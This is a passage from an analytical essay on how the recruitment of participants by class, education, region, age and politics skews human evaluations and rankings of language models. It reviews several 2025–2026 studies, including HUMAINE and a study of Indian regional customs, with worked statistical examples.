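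Evaluators could test this with the prompts that Bassignana and colleagues have published. Current models would answer all 6,482, and judges from every class would rate the answers without knowing who wrote the prompts. If answers to lower- and upper-class writers' prompts got similar ratings, a class skew among prompt writers would have little effect on scores. If answers to lower-class writers' prompts were rated worse only because the prompts covered harder topics, evaluators could correct the mix of topics without recruiting anyone new. If a gap in ratings remained between the two groups' prompts on the same topic, and appeared again with new participants, it would be strong evidence that a test needs lower-class writers.

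The published data are probably large enough to reveal a serious problem. If 200 people in each of the two classes supplied an average of 6.5 prompts, and results from the same person correlate at 0.2, the standard error of the difference would be just under 3 points. An analysis would then usually detect a true gap of 8 points, but not one of 3 points.

### Why education and class belong on the form

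Researchers often record only age, gender and region, because these questions are short and every census has matching figures. But recruitment methods often select most strongly on education. Campus notices do this by design. DSIT found that British graduates are far more likely to use generative AI than people without qualifications, so recruiting chatbot users has a similar effect.

Quotas on other traits don't remove this skew. In PRISM, 59 percent of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and Kirk and colleagues say the sample is still too educated. But the 41 percent without a degree was a larger share than in five earlier projects that collected human ratings for language models, where it ranged from 0 to 35 percent.

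Kirk and colleagues asked participants about education and employment but left both out of their analysis of topics. As a result, PRISM, the best-known dataset on who writes which prompts, has yielded estimates of how topics vary by religion and ethnicity but not by education. The data are public, so other researchers could easily add education to the same calculation.

If a dataset's makers never asked participants about their social class, that information is probably lost. Kimi's guesses about education were no better than chance, so an evaluator can't expect to recover it from the prompts. One question about a participant's highest qualification would be enough for weighting, because the answers can be compared with census figures. Most countries have no such figures for the ladder, but it could reveal differences that education misses, such as between a graduate in debt and one choosing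 investments.

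## Recruiting by region in two Asian studies

How much a regional skew matters depends on the questions in the test. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, sorts questions by how their answers depend on place. An arithmetic problem has the same answer everywhere, so it doesn't matter where the people who write the answer key come from. Other questions have different correct answers in different regions, so a key written in one region can be wrong in another. Some questions have a single answer that appears mainly in local sources, and a sample without local people will probably leave such questions out.

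A regional skew can also raise a model's score if the model does better on questions about the overrepresented region. *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about France, found that all three model families tested did better on the capital region than on the other regions. A similar pattern in Denmark could help explain why DaKultur's participants from the Capital Region approved slightly more answers than other participants did.

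### Five people in each Indian region

Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, asked people across India the same questions about everyday customs. They divided the country into North, South, East, West and Central, and recruited five people for each region through Prolific. Participants had to have lived in their region for more than half their lives. A 25-year-old who left Kolkata for Mumbai at 18 would count as eastern.

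The researchers took eight areas of life, such as food, finance and festivals, from a classification that anthropologists use. GPT-4 drafted most of the questions and the researchers edited them, so self-selection among the participants could affect the answers but not the choice of topics. All 25 people answered all 611 questions, which were split into 41 forms. Each form took 20 to 67 minutes, so the full set took each person between 14 and 46 hours, paid at $8 an hour. The time required must have put off many people with full-time jobs.

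A region had an agreed answer if at least four of its five participants gave the same one. This happened in at least one region for 515 questions and in all five regions for 132. The five regions' answers matched on 52 of those 132 questions, or 39.4 percent. The paper's abstract gives this figure as a share of "questions" without mentioning the restriction to those 132. The same 52 questions are 10 percent of the 515, but that figure exaggerates regional differences because the 515 include questions on which people within a region disagreed.

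Members of a five-person panel often disagree even when answers don't vary by region. If 80 percent of people everywhere in India gave the same answer to a question, a panel would reach the four-person threshold 74 percent of the time. All five panels would reach it only 22 percent of the time.

The published comparison of topics can't separate differences between regions from differences between people in the same region. All five regions agreed on 12 of 53 questions about traffic and transport, three of 50 about food, and two of 109 about festivals and rituals. Festivals probably do divide the regions most. For games at the harvest festival, the southern answer was Jallikattu, a contest with bulls, and the central answer was kite flying.

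### How one region produces a wrong answer key

Two of the questions had an agreed answer in every region.

| Region | When are discounts most common? | What is the most common gift to new parents? |
|---|---|---|
| North | Diwali | Jewellery |
| South | Diwali and Pongal | Bangles |
| East | Durga Puja | Clothes |
| West | Diwali | Clothes |
| Central | Diwali | Jewellery and sweets |

If an evaluator recruited only in the East and used the responses as the answer key for the whole country, the key would list Durga Puja, which has its largest following in the East, as the festival when discounts are most common. Model A, which answers "Diwali", would score 0, and model B, which answers "Durga Puja", would score 100 percent.

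If each region has its own key and equal weight, model A is right in the North, West and Central regions. Under the study's scoring, it is half right in the South because it leaves out Pongal, a southern harvest festival. Model A then scores 3.5 out of 5, or 70 percent, and model B scores 20 percent, so the eastern key had reversed the ranking.

Many questions on a full test would have the same answer in every region. If one question in ten were like this one, the eastern key would lower model A's overall score by 7 points and raise model B's by 8, which is still enough to change the order of two models with similar scores.

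A balanced national sample would rank these two models correctly, but it would not produce a correct answer key. A majority vote would make "Diwali" the answer for India, so a model that correctly told someone in Kolkata to wait for Durga Puja would be marked wrong. The evaluator needs a separate key for each region and has to state the region in each question.

### How much the regions really disagree

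The gift question is less clear because three of the five regions gave overlapping answers (bangles are jewellery). Madhusudan and colleagues counted two regions as agreeing only if their answers described exactly the same practice, and they treated "silk" and "silk and cotton" as a disagreement.

This rule had a large effect. GPT-4o first compared the regions under a looser instruction, which accepted any shared idea, and found agreement in 88 percent of comparisons between two regions. The researchers' review reduced this to 59 percent, and reduced agreement among all five regions from 71 to 46 percent. The appendix that gives these figures covers 106 questions instead of 132, which may be why the 46 percent is higher than the 39 percent reported earlier. Some of the researchers' changes must have corrected GPT-4o's mistakes, but a reader who thinks bangles and jewellery are the same kind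 of gift would find India much less divided than the headline figure suggests.

Strict matching between small panels can show regional differences that don't exist. Suppose that in every region of India, nearly everyone mentions jewellery as a gift and 60 percent also mention sweets. A panel of five would include sweets in its agreed answer about a third of the time, and the five panels would give identical answers only 13 percent of the time.

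Chance is unlikely to explain a clear contrast such as that between Durga Puja and Diwali. If 20 percent of people in every region named Durga Puja, fewer than one panel in a hundred would include four people who named it. The study is therefore good evidence that some customs differ by region, but it gives an unreliable estimate of how many.

The same five people answered every question, so one unusual recruit can also affect all of a region's results. If each of five people gives the local answer 85 percent of the time, the panel will agree on 84 percent of questions. If one of them never gives it, the figure drops to 52 percent. The East had an agreed answer to 54 percent of the 515 questions and the West to 69 percent, which Madhusudan and colleagues take as a sign that the East is more diverse. One careless participant could produce a gap of that size. Recruiting a second panel in each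 region and comparing its answers with the first panel's would show how reliable these figures are.

### Which regions the models favoured

Madhusudan and colleagues tested which regions' customs models treat as typically Indian. They gave eight models from 2024 and 2025 79 questions on which at least three regions had different answers, and offered those answers as options without naming the regions. On average, the models picked Central India's answer 37 percent more often than random choice would, and the North's 21 percent more often. They picked the South's answer 12 percent less often than random choice would, the East's 18 percent less and the West's 27 percent less. The researchers suggest that Hindi text and Bollywood films dominate what models learn about India, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

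The researchers report that the bias was highly significant in every model. However, each model answered each question 30 times, and their chi-square test treats the roughly 2,370 answers as independent. If a model gives the same answer to a question nearly every time, its 2,370 answers carry about as much information as 79 independent ones. The largest of the eight test statistics would then fall from 209 to 7, below the 9.5 needed for significance. The models also share the same 79 questions, so their agreement adds little evidence. The models did favour Central and North Indian answers on these questions, but another set of questions might give a different pattern.

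When a question named the region, the models did about equally well for every region, with the share of fully correct answers differing by only 3 to 5 points. A 40-point regional skew in the mix of questions would therefore move a model's score by 2 points at most, provided that each question had the correct answer key. In this study, regional skew is much more harmful among the people who supply the answers than among the questions.

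### Local recruiters in four countries

The figure of five people per region partly reflects cost and partly reflects who has signed up to a recruitment website. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, wanted at least 150 participants from each of China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for a dataset called Re3Culture. They found only dozens of people on Prolific in China and Singapore and hundreds in Japan and South Korea, too few to cover different ages and regions. They instead hired local annotation companies, which could search more widely. This cost between $15 per participant-hour in China and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore, including the companies' recruitment and management.

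Participants filled in questionnaires about their values, then chose prompts (for example, whether a person should avoid the spotlight) from a prepared collection. For each prompt, they ranked the values that should guide the answer and wrote the answer they thought right. The researchers adapted the regional categories to each country. The last column of the table is calculated from the published totals and averages per person.

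| Country | Groups used for region or ethnicity | People who completed the questionnaires | People who did the written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Northeast, Central, Northwest, Southeast, Southwest | 210 | 134 |
| Japan | Major metropolitan areas, elsewhere | 186 | 100 |
| South Korea | Major metropolitan areas, elsewhere | 186 | 97 |
| Singapore | Chinese, Malay, Indian, other ethnic groups | 342 | 173 |

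Singapore is so small that region would matter little there, so ethnicity is a sensible replacement. The Japanese and Korean categories, which came from the local companies, separate big-city residents from everyone else, so a farmer in the far north of Japan is in the same group as one in the far south. A sample could have the right share of people from outside the cities and still leave out most of the country.

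Yao and colleagues selected participants in batches rather than setting fixed quotas for age, gender and region. Five Chinese regions, six adult age groups and two genders already make 60 combinations, with an average of between three and four participants each. They gave each trait a priority, scored the eligible candidates, and selected those with the highest scores. They then raised the priority of groups that were still short and selected the next batch. This is a practical way to avoid large gaps, but it balances the traits one at a time, so nearly all the older participants could live in cities even if the totals for each trait looked right.

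The researchers recruited the planned number of people. It is harder to say how well the sample met the plan for age, gender and region, because they used population statistics as a guide without setting target shares, and they show the results in charts. They say they wanted enough people from each group and did not try to match the population exactly.

Only about 504 of the 924 participants did the written tasks, and only Singapore still had more than 150 participants. The people who continued may differ from those who stopped after the questionnaires. Other researchers could check this using the dataset's files, which link each answer to its writer's age, gender and place of residence.

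Re3Culture also offers some evidence on whether coverage within a country matters. On one of the values questionnaires, scored from 0 to 5, countries differed from each other by an average of 0.354 points, and groups within a country, such as age groups or regions, differed by 0.306. But small groups differ partly by chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, two random groups of 30 people from the same country would differ by about 0.17 on average, and two groups of 200 by about 0.06. So the true differences within countries are probably smaller than the measured ones. The 0.306 figure also combines age, gender, region and ethnicity, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from region.

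### Who fills a regional quota

A quota can guarantee five people from South India, but those five may not be typical of the region. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that Prolific favours English speakers who are comfortable online, and that rural customs may differ. Yao and colleagues accepted only people with at least some familiarity with language models. As with quotas by advertisement, the recruits can match the population on the quota trait but differ from it on any other.

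This could hide regional differences as well as create them. English-speaking professionals in Chennai and Delhi may live more similarly than villagers in those regions do, so a study of professionals would overstate how much the regions agree. Differences that appear regional may also have another source. South India includes speakers of Tamil, Malayalam, Telugu and Kannada, with different food and festivals. A panel of five can barely include one speaker of each, and a panel mostly from one state would report that state's customs as those of the whole south. Caste and religion could have similar effects, and the study did not analyse either.

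Small panels are less of a problem when researchers can check the answers against other sources. *RegioZH* (2026), a test of regional varieties of Chinese with 2,607 items, used only three annotators per region but required them to verify each expression's meaning in dictionaries, news articles and other references. Customs such as what neighbours bring to new parents are harder to check because few such references cover them.

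The wording of the question also affects how typical the participants need to be. Madhusudan and colleagues asked what people do "in your region", and a graduate in Kolkata can correctly report that shops cut their prices at Durga Puja even if most people there have less education. Re3Culture asked participants for their own values and, separately, for the values they thought their community held, and the two sets of answers differed. Judging a chatbot's answer is closer to stating one's own values. Five graduates may know the local customs well, but their judgments may still be a poor guide to which answers their neighbours would approve of.

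## HUMAINE: balanced recruitment and census weighting

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a ranking of chatbots based on votes from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain who compared 28 language models. HUMAINE has roughly 2,000 comparisons from each group it covers, and its makers weight the results to match the population. By contrast, one unusual recruit could change the results for an Indian region, because each region had only five people.

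All three authors work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants. Prolific sells access to participants, and its customer page *End-to-end evaluation and training data. Managed for you* advertises more than 300,000 verified people for testing and training AI. The authors therefore have a commercial interest in finding that open arenas give misleading rankings and that recruited samples correct them. However, they have published the votes, and other researchers have already reanalysed them.

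### How participants compared the models

Petrova and colleagues divided participants by age, ethnicity and political party, separately in each country, which gave 22 groups. Prolific's launch article, *HUMAINE* (2025), gives a target of about 1,000 people per group. A Hispanic Democrat aged 30 belongs to three groups and could take part once for each.

Each participant talked to two unnamed models side by side about a topic they chose. The instructions said the topic should be relevant to their work, studies, hobbies or daily life. Every message went to both models. After at least three messages, participants picked a winner or declared a tie on four qualities, such as task performance and communication style, and then overall. The task took about 15 minutes and paid £9 an hour.

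This is closer to ordinary use than a single test question, but the rules still influenced the conversations. Software warned people who typed single words or jumped between unrelated topics, as real users sometimes do. A follow-up about something in only one model's answer may also have made little sense as a prompt for the other model. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, classified 71.5 percent of the conversations as requests for information and only 2.4 percent as requests for technical help. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9 percent.

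### From votes to a population ranking

Simple win rates would be misleading because software chose pairs whose outcome looked most uncertain, so strong models mostly faced other strong models. Petrova and colleagues instead used an extended version of the Bradley-Terry model, the method behind compar:IA's leaderboard. It gives each language model a skill, *θ*, and an adjustment, *u*, for each group. The adjustment is positive if the group likes the model more than its skill suggests. On each trait, a model's adjustments average zero across the groups.

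For a particular voter, the method adds up a language model's adjustments for that person's age, ethnicity and party. Call the total *d*. Model A's advantage over model B for that voter is then:

*η* = *θ*(A) − *θ*(B) + (*d*(A) − *d*(B))/√3

Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. The advantage determines how likely each outcome is:

P(A wins) = exp(*η*)/*Z*

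P(tie) = *ν*/*Z*

P(B wins) = exp(−*η*)/*Z*

Here *Z* = exp(*η*) + exp(−*η*) + *ν*, so the three probabilities add up to 1. A larger *ν* makes ties more common.

Suppose A has a skill of −0.02, B has a skill of 0.02, and *ν* is 0.22, which makes evenly matched models tie about 10 percent of the time. A's adjustment is 0.15 for people aged 18 to 34, zero for those aged 35 to 54, and −0.15 for those aged 55 and over. B's adjustments have the opposite signs, and ethnicity and party make no difference. For a voter aged 18 to 34, A's advantage is −0.04 + 0.30/√3, or 0.13. The last column of the table counts a win as one point and a tie as half a point.

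| Age group | A's advantage | A wins | B wins | A's expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | 0.13 | 51% | 39% | 0.56 |
| 35 to 54 | −0.04 | 43% | 47% | 0.48 |
| 55 and over | −0.21 | 36% | 55% | 0.41 |

Researchers have to estimate the adjustments from the votes. Each of HUMAINE's groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, and a typical model appeared in only 130 to 190 of them. Adjustments estimated separately from so few votes would be imprecise, so Petrova and colleagues used partial pooling, which pulls every adjustment towards zero.

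A number called *τ*, estimated separately for each trait, controls how much the adjustments shrink. If age groups differ consistently, *τ* for age is large and the age adjustments stay large, but if the differences look like noise, *τ* is small and the adjustments nearly vanish. An adjustment with standard error *s* keeps roughly a fraction *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²) of its size. With *τ* at 0.10, an adjustment of 0.20 shrinks to 0.10 if its standard error is 0.10, but only to 0.16 if its standard error is 0.05. The shrinkage stops a few unusual voters from moving the ranking, but it also hides part of any real difference, especially in small groups.

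Post-stratification comes last. Instead of weighting individual voters, the method weights the adjustments by each group's share of the population, *q*:

population skill = *θ* + (Σ *q* × *u*)/√3

The three age groups make up 29, 33 and 38 percent of American adults, according to census estimates quoted in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026). A's population skill is therefore −0.02 + (0.29 × 0.15 − 0.38 × 0.15)/√3, or −0.028, and B's is 0.028. B ranks first, and A's expected score against B is 0.48 points. If an arena's visitors were 70 percent young, 20 percent middle-aged and 10 percent older, and nobody corrected for this mix, A's expected score would be 0.53 points and A would rank first.

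The census weights contribute very little to that correction. Counting the three age groups equally would also give A 0.48 points, because the groups are nearly the same size in the population. The weights matter more for ethnicity, since White people make up 58 percent of Americans in the same census estimates but are only one of HUMAINE's four American ethnic groups.

Balanced recruitment makes the adjustments precise enough to use. An arena that recorded its visitors' ages could do the same calculation, but if it had few older visitors, the adjustments for that group would be very uncertain, and partial pooling would shrink them. The published ranking would then stay too close to young visitors' preferences.

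Petrova and colleagues calculate a model's final score by adding up its expected points against all 27 opponents. They repeat this for many plausible values of the skills and adjustments, which shows how certain each rank is.

### How the ranking changed with age

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28 models. This ranking reflects the models available in 2025. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, an update with data up to June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked fifth of 51 models.

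Petrova and colleagues measured how far each model's rank within a group was from its overall rank. The average distance was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by about nine places on average, so even the age groups broadly agreed.

Some models' rankings changed much more. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in both countries. Recruiting only young Americans would therefore have produced a different winner from recruiting only older ones.

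Some of this movement must be due to chance. Within a single group's votes, the standard error of a typical model's win rate is about 4 points, and many models in the lower half of the table are closer together than that. But the ethnic and political groups supplied about as many votes as the age groups, so chance alone should produce similar averages for all three. The larger figure for age therefore probably reflects a real difference.

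The order of the other two traits, ethnicity and politics, is less certain. Prolific's launch article, which covered 27 models and fewer votes than the later paper, described disagreement as moderate between ethnic groups and low between political groups. The later paper reported the reverse order.

A shift of several places can also correspond to a small difference in preference. In the 2026 update, Prolific reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1 percent of the variation in people's judging habits, such as how much they write in their comments. That figure does not cover which model they choose, but Prolific makes a similar point about votes. Votes between neighbouring models in the middle of the table split almost evenly, so a slight difference in a group's preferences can move a model several places while barely helping to predict an individual's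 vote.

The update also found that rankings differed by country. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's best model, all from China, ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain. Anthropic's Claude Opus models and OpenAI's GPT chat models ranked three to four places higher in Britain. The company chose these examples, so they don't show that country matters more than age overall. But a combined ranking does depend on how much weight each country gets.

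The company apparently recruited few new participants for the new models. The total rose from 23,404 to 23,707 people, while the update includes 50,769 votes with a clear winner, more than twice the number of comparisons in the paper. Either returning participants cast most of the new votes, or the earlier total included some people more than once. The published method has no term for the individual voter, so it treats one person's repeated votes as independent. With about two votes per person and a correlation of 0.2 between the votes of the same person, this assumption would overstate the effective sample size by about a fifth, or more if some people voted many times.

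### One trait at a time

The method adds together the effects of age, ethnicity and party, and weights each trait separately. It therefore assumes that being young changes a Republican's preferences by the same amount as a Democrat's.

Suppose this is false, and A's advantage over B is 0.2 among young Republicans and older Democrats but −0.2 among young Democrats and older Republicans. In a sample with equal numbers of all four groups, A's advantage averages zero for each age group and each party, so every adjustment is zero and the models appear tied. Suppose also that half the population is young and half is Republican, but 70 percent of young people are Democrats and 70 percent of older people are Republicans. A's true average advantage is then 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.2, or −0.08. Weighting by age and party separately can't reveal this, because the sample already matches the population on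 both traits.

Petrova and colleagues examined whether combinations of two traits helped explain how often people declared a tie, beyond the traits' separate effects. They report that these combinations explained between 7 percent (age and party in the United States) and 50 percent (party and ethnicity in Britain) of the variation in tie rates between groups.

The differences behind these percentages are small. In the United States, no combination differed from the simple sum by more than 2 percentage points. With a tie rate of about 11 percent, a group of 500 votes has a standard error of 1.4 points, so chance could produce most of that. In Britain the largest difference was 8.5 points, but the smallest combination, Black supporters of Reform UK, had only 26 votes and a standard error of about 6 points. The analysis also covers only ties. Two groups could declare ties equally often and still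 prefer different models, so the assumption remains largely untested for model preferences, where it matters most.

Adding combinations of traits to the ranking would leave little data for each combination. When Petrova and colleagues divided voters by all three traits at once, the median combination had only 105 observations to cover 28 models.

Petrova and colleagues describe the weights for all three traits as census data, but neither country's census asks about party, so the political shares must come from elsewhere. Party support also changes much faster than the share of people over 55. Britons who support none of the five listed parties have no political group of their own.

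The weights don't include gender or education, as Petrova and colleagues acknowledge. Recruiting equal numbers of women and men would be enough to address the modest gender differences in topic that PRISM found. Omitting education is a bigger problem, because Prolific samples tend to contain too many graduates even when they match the census on other traits.

### Different questions or different tastes

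Participants chose their own topics, so a group's adjustment reflects both what its members asked and how they judged the answers. Suppose people of every age prefer model A to model B 60 percent of the time in conversations about sport and 45 percent of the time in conversations about health. If 60 percent of young people's conversations are about sport and the rest are about health, A wins 54 percent of their votes. If only 20 percent of older people's conversations are about sport and the rest are about health, A wins 48 percent of theirs, so the two groups rank the models differently even though they have the same preferences on each topic.

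This combined result is useful for someone choosing a chatbot for older people, but the cause matters more to someone repairing a skewed test. If topics explain the difference, the test needs prompts from older people but anyone could judge the answers, whereas if tastes explain it, the test needs older judges too.

As with DaKultur, researchers could separate the two by comparing groups within each topic or by having new people judge the existing conversations. Only Prolific can arrange new judgements, because it keeps the conversations private so that developers can't train models to do well on the ranking. In its launch article, Prolific listed the interaction between topics and demographic traits for further work.

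A study with fixed prompts found much less disagreement. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) invited people through the newsletters and forums of seven advertising and marketing organisations. The 678 volunteers made 11,012 comparisons of short campaign ideas that 16 language models had written for 100 brands. The researchers wrote the prompts, so the volunteers only judged the ideas. Removing the few participants from outside the industry left the ranking "essentially unchanged".

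This result is encouraging for volunteer recruitment, but removing a small minority of voters would change the results little even if they voted quite differently from the rest. If outsiders had cast 5 percent of the votes and chosen one model 20 percentage points more often than professionals did, dropping them would have changed its win rate by only 1 percentage point.

The comparison between men and women is more informative. Men cast 6,860 of the votes and women 3,871. DeepSeek Chat came first among men and DeepSeek Reasoner first among women, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet second in both groups. The average model appeared in about 480 of the women's comparisons, so its win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, and chance could easily explain the different winners. Rankings were also broadly similar across the age groups between 25 and 64. The clearest difference was by country. Americans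 favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in Britain and Australia.

All the models performed similarly on this benchmark. The best would beat the worst only about 61 percent of the time. Small differences between groups could easily have changed such a close ranking, so it is somewhat reassuring that the ranking stayed stable across age groups. But with gaps this small, it hardly matters to a user which model comes first.

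Bhat and colleagues may have found less disagreement than HUMAINE because everyone judged the same kinds of prompt. The answers were also single sentences of plain text, which left little room for differences in length, formatting or conversational style. And the participants shared a profession, so strategists of different ages may have learned to judge campaign ideas similarly. The two studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to separate these explanations.

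### Prolific members and other people

Balanced groups and census weights cannot correct the bias if people over 55 on Prolific prefer different models from other people over 55. Pauketat and colleagues at the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI, tested whether Prolific members give typical answers. In November and December 2024, they gave the same survey to 1,510 Americans from Prolific and 1,099 recruited by the polling company Ipsos. They used the sampling option that Prolific sells as representative.

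The two samples had almost the same mix of ages and equal numbers of men and women, to within a percentage point, but differed greatly on traits for which Prolific had no quota.

| | Prolific | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Had talked with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
| Had no listed experience of robots or AI | 16% | 48% |
| Used AI at work | 31% | 19% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 51% | 39% |
| Did not finish high school | 0.7% | 10.4% |

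The 35-point gap in having talked with an AI is about the same as the gap Enock and Margetts found in a British sample a year later. Only about 11 of the 1,510 Prolific participants had not finished high school, too few to weight reliably by education.

After Pauketat and colleagues weighted the Prolific and Ipsos samples to the census, the two groups' answers still differed significantly on 82 percent of the survey's items. Prolific members showed less moral concern for AI and saw it as less of a threat. Fifty-seven percent of them supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66 percent of the Ipsos sample, a gap of more than four standard errors.

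The weighted Prolific sample had an effective size of 1,269, larger than the Ipsos sample's 1,023, so effective sample size did not indicate the difference in attitudes.

The researchers then estimated how much of each gap came from differences in traits such as age, income, politics and exposure to AI. These differences explained only 4 percent of the gap in moral concern and 8 percent of the gap in caution about artificial sentience. On the other four measures, they predicted a gap in the opposite direction. Prolific members showed less moral concern for AI even though they had more exposure to it, and people with more exposure tended to show more concern. Adding exposure to the weights would therefore have made the gap in moral concern slightly larger.

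The Ipsos sample is an imperfect standard. Ipsos drew it from several online panels, including those of Dynata and Disqo, so its members had also signed up to answer surveys online. A random sample that included people who are offline might differ even more from the Prolific sample. On some questions, the Ipsos respondents may also have given less typical answers than the Prolific respondents did.

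People's opinions about sentient machines may have little to do with which chatbot they think gives better health advice. Nobody appears to have given HUMAINE's task to people from outside Prolific, so the effect of Prolific recruitment on the ranking is unknown. If people who had already talked with an AI chose a model 10 points more often than people who had not, overrepresenting them by 35 percentage points would raise that model's win rate by 3.5 points. A shift of that size could reorder closely matched models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably still have beaten the weakest ones.

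HUMAINE's oldest group is probably the least typical of people its age. DSIT found little use of generative AI among Britons over 75, while everyone in HUMAINE's oldest group had at least joined a website for online studies. That group also combines people aged 56 with people aged 85. If older people who rarely go online differ even more from the young, HUMAINE understates how much preferences vary with age.

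A surplus of experienced people is much less of a problem for a ranking meant for current chatbot users, and may even be an advantage. The weights for such a ranking should come from data on users instead of the census.

### When the weights themselves are uncertain

If groups disagree strongly, even a small error in the weights can change the winner. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three invented models and two language groups. In both groups, model 1 beats model 2 and model 2 beats model 3, but English speakers prefer model 1 to model 3, while Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1. The winner of each matchup takes 80 percent of the group's votes.

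The researchers replace the ranking with a maximal lottery, which gives each model a probability. The probabilities are chosen so that a model drawn according to them would win at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. If English speakers make up 51 percent of the population, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 overall and gets a probability of 100 percent. If they make up 49 percent, model 3 narrowly beats model 1. The lottery then gives models 1 and 3 about 49.5 percent each and model 2 the remaining 1 percent, so a two-point change in the weights roughly halves model 1's probability.

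To avoid this, Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which sets the probabilities to give the best result under the least favourable weights. If the weights in the example could take any value, the robust lottery would give model 1 a probability of two thirds and model 2 one third. A model drawn this way would win at least 40 percent of the time against any opponent in either language group. Model 1 on its own would win only 20 percent of the time against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

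Khalaf and colleagues then applied the method to HUMAINE votes on 15 models, grouping the voters first by ethnicity and then by party. They calculated the lotteries from 80 percent of the votes and tested them on the rest. As they allowed for larger errors in the weights, the win rate rose in the worst-served groups and fell modestly in the best-served ones.

Some of that gain may be unrelated to differences between groups. A lottery that puts all its probability on one model can pick one that did well by chance in the first 80 percent of the votes, and spreading the probability reduces this risk. On LMArena, where Khalaf and colleagues grouped votes by language, the robust lottery reduced the gap between its results on old and new votes from about 6 points to 2.

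The HUMAINE paper also reports that ethnic and political groups often preferred opposite models when they compared the same pair. The small number of votes per pair weakens this evidence. The largest ethnic group cast 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392, an average of about 136 and 13 votes for each of the 105 pairs of models. If both groups truly preferred the same model in 55 percent of votes, they would still appear to disagree by chance on nearly 40 percent of such pairs.

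The vote counts also show the limits of balanced recruitment. Of the four ethnic groups that Khalaf and colleagues analysed, the largest cast 62 percent of the votes, probably because most of the people recruited for the age and party groups also belonged to it. The four political groups were Democrats, Republicans, American independents and Labour supporters, so a disagreement between Labour supporters and the others could reflect country rather than politics.

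A lottery is practical for a service that can offer several models, but not for a hospital that has to choose one. A service that knows which group a user belongs to could offer that group's favourite model instead. Khalaf and colleagues did not group the HUMAINE voters by age, although the original study found the most disagreement between age groups, and a robust lottery might help most there.
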